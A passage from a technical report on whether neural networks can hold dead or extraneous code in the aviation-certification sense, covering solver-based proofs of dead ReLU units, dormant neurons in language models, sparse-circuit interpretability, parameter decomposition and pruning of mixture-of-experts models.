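| off | on | x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, the problem of maximizing a linear formula under linear inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.5, the sum in k never exceeds −0.5, so k is dead.

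Mixed-integer linear programming puts all the rows into one problem by giving each unit a switch. Serra and colleagues write a unit's weighted sum g as the difference of two non-negative numbers, h and h̄, and add a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

g = h − h̄

h ≤ H·z

h̄ ≤ H̄·(1 − z)

H and H̄ are constants at least as large as h and h̄ can be. When z = 1, h̄ must be zero and h equals the sum. When z = 0, h must be zero. Together the constraints reproduce ReLU. The solver then maximises the sum in the unit under test. To avoid trying every combination of switches, it first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an upper limit for many combinations at once. It splits a group of combinations only if the group's limit is too loose. It can stop as soon as it finds an upper limit below zero, which proves the unit dead, or an input that makes the sum positive, which proves it alive.

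An engineer can also ask a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver whether any input in the domain makes the unit's sum positive. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the unit is dead. *MUC-G4* (2025), which verifies compressed networks with an SMT solver, replaces the on-or-off condition of undecided units with looser linear constraints, so the solver has fewer on and off cases to check separately. If the looser problem has no solution, the exact problem has none either.

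Such proofs usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed program rounds its numbers. The margin of 0.1 in h3 is far larger than any rounding error in such a short sum, but for a unit whose largest sum was −0.000000001, the proof would need to account for rounding.

With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of switches. Solvers skip most of them on many real problems, but no known method always can. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) revisits an earlier result by Katz and colleagues about whether some input that satisfies given linear conditions leads to an output that satisfies others. Whether a unit's sum can be positive is a question of this type. A single linear program can quickly check a proposed setting of all the switches, but finding the right setting may take exponentially long.

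*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is no easier in the worst case for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers only four units wide. One of its constructions appends a unit that computes ReLU(1/4 − N(x)), where N is the output of the original network. That unit is dead exactly when N never falls below 1/4.

Engineers therefore often settle for the dead units they can find with little compute. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses fast bounds, tighter than plain interval bounds, to find inactive neurons and delete them before verifying a network. According to the paper, these bounds miss some inactive neurons, and finding every one is generally impractical.

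### Why equivalence is decidable here

Deleting several units at once is exact if the smaller network agrees with the original everywhere in the domain. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree, but one can for ReLU networks. The difference between two ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, and each of its units is either on or off, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. Within each pattern the difference is a linear formula, and linear programming can check whether it is nonzero anywhere in the domain. If it is zero throughout every pattern, the networks are equivalent.

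The method works only for domains that linear inequalities can describe, such as all images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. This excludes domains such as all images a particular camera might take of a runway.

The procedure always finishes, but it may take a long time. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) uses the same argument to show that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equal is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" can be verified quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is the on-off patterns at a point where the networks disagree. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), testing equivalence on all real inputs is efficient for networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more, it is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the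 hardest problems in coNP. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an efficient test for two hidden layers under restrictions on their widths and on coincidences among the weights, and shows that the problem is hard again without those restrictions. Allowing a tolerance does not make the problem easier in general, since *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that showing two networks always stay within a given distance of each other is also coNP-complete.

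ReLU matters to this argument because it makes the network piecewise linear. For deep networks that use tanh and similar functions, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that verification is equivalent to a problem in real arithmetic extended with the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the mid-twentieth century whether any algorithm can decide all statements in that arithmetic, and the question is still open.

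### Dead units in image classifiers

Serra and colleagues looked for dead units in networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 pixels, and the domain was every combination of pixel values from 0 to 1. The networks had two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 units each. Some training runs added an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them towards zero. The researchers trained 31 networks for each width and penalty. These are the averages for the widest networks, which had 200 hidden units.

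| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Dead units | Always-active units | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 385 s |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 | 456 s |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 | 421 s |

About 15 per cent of the units in the middle row's networks were dead, which refutes the claim that every unit of a trained network matters. These networks were also slightly more accurate than the ones trained without a penalty. But the top row is equally strong evidence for the opposite view, since the search found no dead units at any of the three widths without a penalty. All the removed units were dead, since none of the always-active units turned out to be a combination of others. With the larger penalty, only about 45 of the 200 units could be on for some inputs and off for others.

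Solving a separate problem for every unit limited the method to small networks. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced these problems with a single search. They first run the training images through the network and list the units that are never on or never off. A solver then looks for an input that switches as many of the listed units as possible to the opposite state. Each time it finds one, it removes the units that switched from the list. When it proves that no input can switch any of the remaining units, each of them is either dead or always active. The median speed-up over the earlier method was 83 times on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

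The faster search handled networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. With a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, Serra and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the units and 40 per cent of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks, and up to 56 per cent of the connections on CIFAR-10. Without a penalty, the removals were again negligible. Some removable connections had such large weights that pruning the smallest weights first would have reached them only after removing 99 per cent of connections. The researchers stopped enlarging the networks when most MNIST runs took more than three hours, and they say the method does not apply to very large networks.

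They also tested what would happen if an engineer skipped the proof and relied on the training images. On MNIST, about 32 per cent of units never changed state on those images, but 1.16 per cent of these units did change on the separate test images. The figures for CIFAR-10 were 41 and 0.60 per cent. These errors are small, but the test images resemble the training images, so the figures are weak evidence about unusual inputs, which worry safety engineers most.

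The full pixel domain has the opposite defect, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. A unit that responds only to static counts as alive, although it may never respond to a digit. Serra and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the sum of all 784 pixels had to lie between 15 and 320, close to the range they had observed, instead of between 0 and 784. This made the search faster in about 70 per cent of the cases that finished. A proof that a unit is dead on the narrower domain holds only if the inputs stay within those limits.

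### How training produces dead units

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a unit's sum is negative on a training example, the unit outputs zero, and a small change in its incoming weights doesn't alter that. Changing its outgoing weights has no effect either, because they multiply zero, so the example doesn't correct any of the unit's weights. If the sum is negative on every example, the error no longer changes the unit's weights at all, although changes in earlier layers may still make the sum positive again.

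A network can start with dead units. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) explains that random starting weights can make every sum in a layer negative, so the layer outputs only zeros and blocks training. *Farkas layers* (2019) reports a result by Lu and colleagues that the probability of such a network being "born dead" approaches one as the number of layers grows. The probability approaches zero as the layers get wider, according to *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021). Developers would soon notice a network that gives the same output for every input, but they could easily miss a few dead units in a working network.

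Units can also become inactive during training. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) trained variants of two well-known image networks on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, units in layers without skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged) were generally active less than half the time, and activity tended to be lower in layers closer to the output. Their analysis of a simplified single unit suggests that dying units learn more slowly and that this can happen whatever the starting weights.

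None of this guarantees a unit that is dead on the whole domain, as the unpenalised MNIST networks show. The ℓ1 penalty acts more directly. Serra and colleagues observed that it made a unit's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias, so the sign of the bias alone can determine the unit's state. If none of the 784 weights exceeds 0.0001 in size, for example, the pixels can shift the sum by at most 0.0784. A bias of −0.1 then makes the unit dead, and a bias of 0.1 makes it always active.

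### Silent units in language models

The largest published counts of "dead" units come from running language models on samples of text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that use ReLU in their feed-forward layers. The models were run on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of encyclopaedia articles, forum posts, legal and medical text, mathematics and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent of units output zero on every token. Units that did so were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had none and normalises its activations at a different point in each layer.

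In this report's terms, these units are dormant. Voita and colleagues say that the units might be impossible to activate or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. Their other findings make the second explanation plausible for at least some units. The largest model had 5,351 units that each responded almost exclusively to a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather". A similar detector for a word missing from the sample would have looked dead. Other units were active only at the first few positions of a text.

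A proof that a unit is dead would have to cover every possible text of up to 2,048 tokens. This may be possible for some units, because most OPT models normalise the inputs to each feed-forward layer, which limits how large they can be. If a unit's bias were negative enough, an engineer could use that limit to prove that no text would activate it. Voita and colleagues only recorded activations, so we can't tell from their counts how many units could be proved dead this way.

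Most newer language models use activation functions that prevent dead units of this kind. GELU multiplies a sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU multiplies it by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = −2, where ReLU gives 0, GELU gives about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24. Both approach zero as z falls further, but the only finite z at which they equal zero is 0. A unit whose sum varies over the domain therefore can't output exactly zero throughout, at least before rounding.

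*Prox* (2026) reports that gated units have largely replaced both ReLU and plain GELU in these models, and that the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral use. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums, u and g, and outputs u·SiLU(g), which is zero only when u or g is zero.

Researchers must choose a threshold to count dead units in such models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) called a GELU or SiLU unit dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, drawn from five sets of questions, comments and film reviews. They called a ReLU unit dead only if its activation was always exactly zero. They examined the first, middle and last blocks of each model.

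| Model | Activation | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits barely changed these shares. The gap between Phi-2 and the gated models is hard to interpret because the same threshold is stricter for SiLU. A GELU unit meets it if its sum stays below about −1.5, but a SiLU unit's sum has to stay below about −3.5. Some gated units that failed the test may therefore be as inactive as the GELU units that passed.

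The threshold also makes deleting one of these GELU or SiLU units approximate rather than exact. An activation of 0.1 can matter if a later weight is large, and in a gated unit, multiplying by the other sum can make a small SiLU value large. An engineer can still remove a SwiGLU unit exactly if its outgoing weights are all zero, or if the weights of either sum are all zero and that sum has no bias. An engineer can also merge two units with identical incoming weights. But as with Sussmann's tanh networks, these removals depend on exact coincidences among the weights.

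## The view that sparse training can separate used from unused parts

Serra and colleagues found no dead units in the networks they trained without a penalty, and most recent language models use activation functions that hardly ever output exactly zero. An engineer who checks units one at a time may therefore find nothing to remove. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their answers, have two ways to get parts that are easier to tell apart. They can train a network under constraints that make each behaviour depend on only a few connections, or they can rewrite a finished network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input.

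If either approach worked fully, an engineer could list the parts needed for the required behaviours and examine the rest, which is close to the search that DO-178C prescribes. But none of these researchers were looking for dead code, and a part that one behaviour doesn't need may be essential to another.

### Few connections or few active units

"Sparse" means mostly zero, and it can describe either a network's weights or its activations. If the weights are sparse, most connections are missing, whatever the input. If the activations are sparse, most units output zero on any given input, but a different input may activate different units.

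The four-unit network has dense weights, because every unit receives both inputs. Its activations are somewhat sparse, because only two of the four units are active on an input such as x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.3.

Sparse activations resemble branching code. In the C function for this network, the line `if (z > 0)` decides whether a unit adds anything to y, so the path through the units depends on the input. The incoming weights and bias correspond to the condition, which the program evaluates every time, while the outgoing weight is part of the body, which runs only when the condition is true.

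A branch that one test skips may be essential in another, and so may a unit such as h4, which acts only in one corner of the domain. A network could need all of its units even though 98 per cent of them are off on any given input, if the units formed fifty equal groups that were each active on different inputs.

A weight of zero contributes nothing on any input, so an engineer can delete the multiplication without proving anything about the input domain. Zero weights don't show whether the network needs its remaining weights, but they do limit what those weights can affect. If no chain of nonzero weights leads from a unit to an output, the unit can't affect that output, and an engineer can check this by following the connections.

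### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks at OpenAI to predict the next token of Python code, as they report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token of the text. Each layer reads from these channels and adds its results back to them.

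After every step, the training procedure kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The network started dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. The procedure still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could come back if it became useful. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

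They also made the activations mildly sparse by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each point in a layer. Whether a ReLU unit is on depends only on its own summed input, but here a unit can turn off because other units' values have increased.

This training left many neurons dead, in the loose sense that they no longer contributed. To reduce the number, the researchers made each neuron keep at least four nonzero weights. They now doubt this choice, because it worsened the predictions and may have kept irrelevant neurons alive. Someone looking for unused parts would prefer to omit the rule, since a neuron that has lost all its outgoing weights can be removed exactly, as described earlier.

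To find the parts behind a behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons and channels, and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. They gave every node an adjustable number that determines whether the node stays, and trained these numbers to keep both the task error and the number of nodes low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

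The search tests each deletion by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Here, each deleted node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The node still contributes a constant to later computations, so the test shows only that the network can do the task without the node varying. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other training text. The researchers found this test much harder to pass. When they instead removed the circuit and left everything else, performance on the task collapsed.

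At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse network had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense network that predicted code equally well. Whether each function is spread over much of a network, as in the influence claim, therefore depends partly on how developers train the network.

### A circuit for closing strings

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. One of the sparse networks handles this in two steps.

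First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The second step uses an attention head, which compares a query at the current position in the text with a key at each earlier position and copies a value mainly from wherever the match is strongest. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. At the end of the string, the head therefore copies the type of the opening mark, and the network predicts the matching mark.

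The whole circuit has twelve nodes and nine edges, so a requirement to close strings correctly can be traced to nine particular weights. Aravantinos and Diehl saw no use in tracing individual weights because nobody could interpret a single neuron. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the circuit result, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks make sense individually, far more than in dense ones.

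To find dead code, however, an engineer has to trace in the other direction, from every weight to some requirement. The circuit's two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks or do nothing. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the wider training data. Gao and colleagues have shown which weights one behaviour needs, but even twenty such lists don't explain the whole network.

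Their circuits can still expose unintended behaviour. Another network decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal that marks opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete network did close nested lists wrongly when they were long enough. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. There is no extra part to delete, because the same averaging gives the right answer on short lists. This is the same kind of fault as the pump function starting the pump when its sensor reads −1.

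Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Making the weights sparser also makes predictions worse. Widening the network improves this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the sparse networks, interpreting one circuit by hand took about a day.

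They also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network's prediction changed as expected. This early result might help engineers study a dense network, but a weight that is zero in the sparse network may have no counterpart in the dense network that is deployed.

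### Splitting trained weights into components

Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls a model's parameters its "source code". Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split that code into pieces after training, without changing what the network computes.

The landing example shows why the pieces needn't be units. It had a runway feature a, which the system needs, and a hangar feature b, which no requirement mentions. Its first layer has the weights on the left below, apart from a factor of 1/√2, with a row for each unit and a column for each feature.

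```
        a   b         a   b         a   b
  u     1   1         1   0         0   1
  v     1  −1    =    1   0    +    0  −1
```

Both pieces on the right involve both units, but the first handles only runways and the second only hangars. If a picture contains no hangar, the second piece multiplies zero, and removing it changes nothing. But deleting either unit would damage the runway reading.

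Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which means that every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column:

P = w·rᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the two lists of numbers as directions. The direction r determines what the component reads from its input, and w determines what it writes to the next layer. The method allows more components than rows or columns, so it can also separate features in superposition.

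A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so researchers need criteria for a good split. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed for each input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). The method estimated how much each component mattered to an output, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones, and trained those to reproduce the output. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researchers had to guess how many to keep.

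Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the guess with a trained function. For each input, it gives every rank-one component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)·s

where s is a random number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole. A component with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish, and the output should stay the same. Training minimises

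L = faithfulness + β1·reconstruction + β2·layerwise reconstruction + β3·importance

The faithfulness term is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The reconstruction term measures how far the output moves when the components shrink at random, and the layerwise term does the same for one layer at a time. The last term adds up the importances, each raised to a power p. Without it, the function could avoid all error by assigning full importance to every component. The three β values set the relative strength of the terms.

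The random shrinking matters because a set of components might be removable together but not separately, like the two lines in Bagnara and colleagues' example that add to and subtract from a counter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that two components that cancel each other should both count as important. Their rule makes it safer to remove components with no importance, but it would also classify a pair that has no effect together as used.

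### Results on toy networks

Researchers first tried the methods on small networks whose ideal components they could work out. One was the network from Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Its ideal components are the five columns of its weight matrix, one for each feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could find at most two components.

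Braun and colleagues recovered all five directions almost perfectly, although the components were about 11 per cent too short. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2025 method reduced that error to less than 1 per cent. They allowed twenty components, and training shrank the fifteen surplus ones to almost nothing, so the spare components didn't lead the method to find parts that weren't there.

In a harder test, a network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. Both methods split its incoming weights into 100 components, one for each input, with each component spread over several neurons. In the outgoing weights, the earlier method also found about 100 components, while the later one found a single block of rank 50 that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result was wrong because the earlier work kept an unsuitable number of components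 per input, though they admit they didn't know beforehand which result to expect.

This disagreement would change how many parts of the same network count as unused. A test of one function leaves 99 pieces of the outgoing weights unexercised under the first answer and none under the second.

Braun and colleagues also noticed that some components "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them. They used 130 components to describe this network, to be sure of getting 100 useful ones. A dead component may only be spare capacity in the description, so it isn't evidence of a dead part in the network.

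### Components that no test needs

*Weights Read and Write Features* says that a component "fires" when its importance rises above zero, and gives the output of a layer as the sum of what the firing components write. This is much like a program with an `if` in front of each component. An engineer could run all the requirements-based tests and record every component that fires.

Such a record of important components would distinguish one test from another, which statement coverage can't do for a network. In the language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed in 2026, 9,972 components were important at least occasionally, and about 205 of them were important at each position in the text.

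It could also find gaps that a count of active units would miss. If every test of the landing system shows a runway without a hangar, units u and v are always active, but the hangar component never fires. The engineer learns that the network contains something the tests haven't exercised, and would then have to decide which of the four explanations for a coverage gap applies.

Under a literal reading of the standard, this component wouldn't count as unexercised code, because the program multiplies its input by the complete matrix on every pass. The separate components exist only in the analyst's description. Developers could make them part of the software by shipping a program that evaluates components one at a time and skips those with zero importance. But that program would also need the function that assigns the importances. In the 2026 work, this function is itself a transformer that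 uses later as well as earlier text, and nobody has written requirements for its weights either.

A record of which components fire could still support a certification argument without being structural coverage in the strict sense. This would require that a component with zero importance has no effect and that the components together make up the network.

### Outside the data

The choice of data can change the components themselves. Suppose a runway and a hangar appear together with equal strength in every picture used for the decomposition, so a = b. The unit v, which computes (a − b)/√2, is then always zero. The method would do best by treating u's weights as one component, needed for every picture with a runway, and v's weights as another, needed for none of them.

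The engineer could delete v's weights without changing the readings on those pictures, but the network needs v to tell runways from hangars. When the aircraft approaches a runway with no hangar, deleting v lowers the reading from 1 to (a + b)/2 = 0.5, as the earlier table of deletions shows.

A component whose importance stays at zero on a sample is therefore only dormant, and none of these methods proves that it is dead.

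Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case, in which someone invents a component for each training example that produces the right output for that example alone. Together, these components would match the network perfectly on the training data but explain nothing about how it works. The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination is meant to exclude such collections, because the invented components would interfere with one another.

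They therefore added an adversary to the training. The training still shrinks components at random, but the adversary also searches for the combination of permitted removals that does the most damage. After training, they measured how far the adversary could move the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
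|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The adversary could weaken or remove each part only to the extent that the method had classed it as unimportant. With enough search, it still found removals that changed the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that hardly matter, and a description that included all of these circuits would be too long to be useful. They suggest accepting a shorter description that holds for the removals and inputs people care about, even if it fails in extremely rare cases. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand a model, but an engineer who wants to delete a component from flight software needs stronger evidence, since unintended functionality is hardest to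 find by testing when it appears only in rare cases.

### What the lists leave out

The 2026 decomposition always adds up to the original matrices, because the researchers put whatever their components don't capture into a remainder for each matrix. They train the remainder to be small and define its importance as zero.

Some remainder is to be expected. The 24 decomposed matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so if they are close to full rank, the 9,972 components that are at least occasionally important cannot rebuild them exactly. The rest must lie in the remainders or in components that are almost never needed, and this is the closest thing in the model to a collection of unused parts. Leaving out the remainders alone raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so they had little effect on average, but deleting them would still change the model's output.

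Keeping only the components with positive importance at each position raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. The short list of 205 components therefore describes a noticeably weaker model.

The researchers also left out the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back, which hold about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The two 2025 methods treated all the biases as one component that is always active, so neither would detect an unneeded bias.

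Decomposing a large model completely would take a great deal of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all component. They extracted a part of a small language model that deals only with CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. An engineer could use the same method to find what a particular requirement depends on. But any behaviour that nobody thought to ask about would remain in the catch-all, so a search for dead or extraneous code would have to begin there.

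The 67-million-parameter language model is about a thousandth the size of the largest OPT model that Voita and colleagues examined. Size may be a smaller obstacle in aviation, where a network might only have to recognise a type of LED. A landing system would need a vision model, and Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models among the things they still want to try.

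## The view that switchable modules can stand in for deactivated code

The components Bushnaq and colleagues found exist only in their description of the network, so an engineer cannot remove one from the running program. An engineer could instead build a network from separate modules and switch off the ones a given aircraft does not need. A switched-off module would resemble deactivated code, like the pump's mode 2 branch when another aircraft model uses that branch.

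Developers would have to show that nothing can turn the module on by accident. They would also be assuming that turning off the module turns off its function. In the pump program, only the mode 2 branch stops the pump for maintenance, so skipping that branch removes the function. But in a network, the layers that stay on may have learned part of what the module does.

### Three ways to switch a module

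A layer built from modules can add up their outputs:

h_out = m1·E1(h_in) + … + mN·EN(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, E1 to EN are the modules (each a small network), and each m determines how much of a module's output the layer uses. The designs differ mainly in what sets m.

The simplest switch is fixed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model called GRAM in which every m is 0 or 1. The first module is always on, and whoever deploys the model sets the others beforehand. No input can change the settings, so engineers don't need a proof about the input domain. As with any configuration setting, they need evidence that each one is right for the aircraft and that a memory fault cannot flip it. Deleting a switched-off module's weights from the product removes the risk that a fault will turn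 it on.

Whether a switched-off module counts as deactivated depends on how the programmer writes the switch. If the program computes every module and multiplies the result by m, a switched-off module still runs on every pass, so it is effectless rather than deactivated. If its arithmetic overflowed to infinity, however, multiplying by zero would give "not a number", which could spread to the output. An `if` that skips the module avoids this and leaves a gap in the coverage record, which engineers can explain in the usual way.

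In the second design, only some configurations load the extra part. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a pair of small matrices U and V whose product changes an existing weight matrix from W to W + U·V. An aircraft without the adapter file computes with W alone. The evidence for deactivation then concerns the loading procedure, much as it does for parameter data items. But if someone adds the product into W before shipping, there is no separate file to leave out.

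Optional parts can also interfere with each other. Roland and colleagues found that performance generally fell when they switched on more than one adapter, whereas GRAM's modules worked together even though they were never all switched on at once during training. Four optional parts give sixteen configurations, so testing one may reveal little about how another behaves.

The third design is a mixture of experts, which many large language models use. A small learned router scores the modules, called experts, for each token, then runs the k highest-scoring ones and weights their outputs. Here m depends on the input. The router acts like an `if` statement, but its condition was learned in training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for that condition.

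### A router that never selects one expert

Suppose a router gives expert A the score 1.1 + x1 and expert B the score x2, and runs only the expert with the higher score. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the scores is

A − B = 1.1 + x1 − x2 ≥ 1.1 + 0 − 1 = 0.1

Expert A outscores expert B by at least 0.1 on every expected input, so the router never selects B, and an engineer can delete B without changing the output for those inputs. But if a faulty sensor sends x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.5, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.5, so the program runs B. A fixed switch would keep B off in this case too.

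Proving that a router never selects expert B is another form of the dead-unit problem. The router can select B only where B's score minus expert A's is at least zero, so an engineer can bound that difference with the same methods that bound a unit's weighted sum. The same difficulties arise in later layers. With more than two experts, different experts may outscore B on different inputs, so the proof has to consider them together.

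The proof also depends on the router running only the top-scoring expert. If it ran the top two, B would always run. If it mixed both outputs using softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, B's share would reach 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 47.5 per cent, where the scores are closest.

Ordinary training discourages experts that never run. Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give as

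L = n·(f1·P1 + … + fn·Pn)

where n is the number of experts the router can choose from, f is the fraction of tokens it sends to an expert, and P is the average probability it assigns to that expert. Two experts with equal shares give L = 1. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the router in the example gives about 1.5, so the penalty would push it towards using B. An engineer who wants B off would do better to delete B's row from the router, which makes the choice fixed as far as B is concerned.

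### What experts specialise in

Deleting an expert removes a function only if the expert contains it. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes two rival accounts of what an expert does. It may concentrate on one coherent domain, such as medicine, or it may serve a collection of unrelated small domains, like a polysemantic unit. For each part of a large text collection, the paper compares that part's share of an expert's tokens with its share of the whole collection. Some experts' tokens strongly overrepresent certain parts, but the paper presents individual experts only as illustrations.

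Other findings from 2026 count against the idea that each expert has its own subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects. In each model, a compact group of experts, which they call a "Standing Committee", received most of the routing whatever the subject. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the others handled specialised knowledge. The experiments on EMO included a standard model whose routing grouped tokens by surface features, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so an engineer who wanted to remove its knowledge of gambling would find no gambling expert to switch off.

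Experts may also be the wrong size of unit to compare with deactivated code. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) attributes specialisation to particular neurons, within and across experts. It tests this by keeping the neurons that matter most across several domains and deleting the rest. In six models, keeping 90 per cent of the neurons preserved between 95 and 104 per cent of the original performance, depending on the model and the variant of the method. Keeping half preserved between 44 and 88 per cent. So even selecting individual neurons did not identify a half that could be deleted without reducing performance.

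### Deleting experts that seldom run

An engineer might count how often each expert runs during the tests and delete the least used. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compares this rule with others. The table gives the scores it reports on one benchmark, where the full model scored 97.9. The REAP rule considers both the size of an expert's output and the weight the router gives it.

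| Experts kept per layer | Random choice | Most frequently used | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 75.9 |
| 48 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 93.7 |
| 64 | 27.1 | 74.9 | 96.6 |

Choosing which experts to keep by how often they run works much better than choosing at random, but with 64 experts left it still loses 23 points, compared with about one for REAP. An expert that rarely runs may matter a lot when it does, as h4 did in its corner of the square.

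The choice of rule matters less when engineers delete only a few experts. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026), deleting 10 per cent of the experts by frequency left an average score of 46.6, while four other rules left between 47.7 and 49.0. But deleting a few experts can still do serious damage if each one is a large part of its layer. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) removed two of the eight experts in each layer of the language model Mixtral. The model kept 98 per cent of its average accuracy when the experts were chosen with REAP, but only 63 per cent with the paper's own method, MESA.

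Even the 98 per cent is weak evidence for a safety engineer, because it is an average over benchmarks. Removing an expert that handles one rare and dangerous condition might not change that average.

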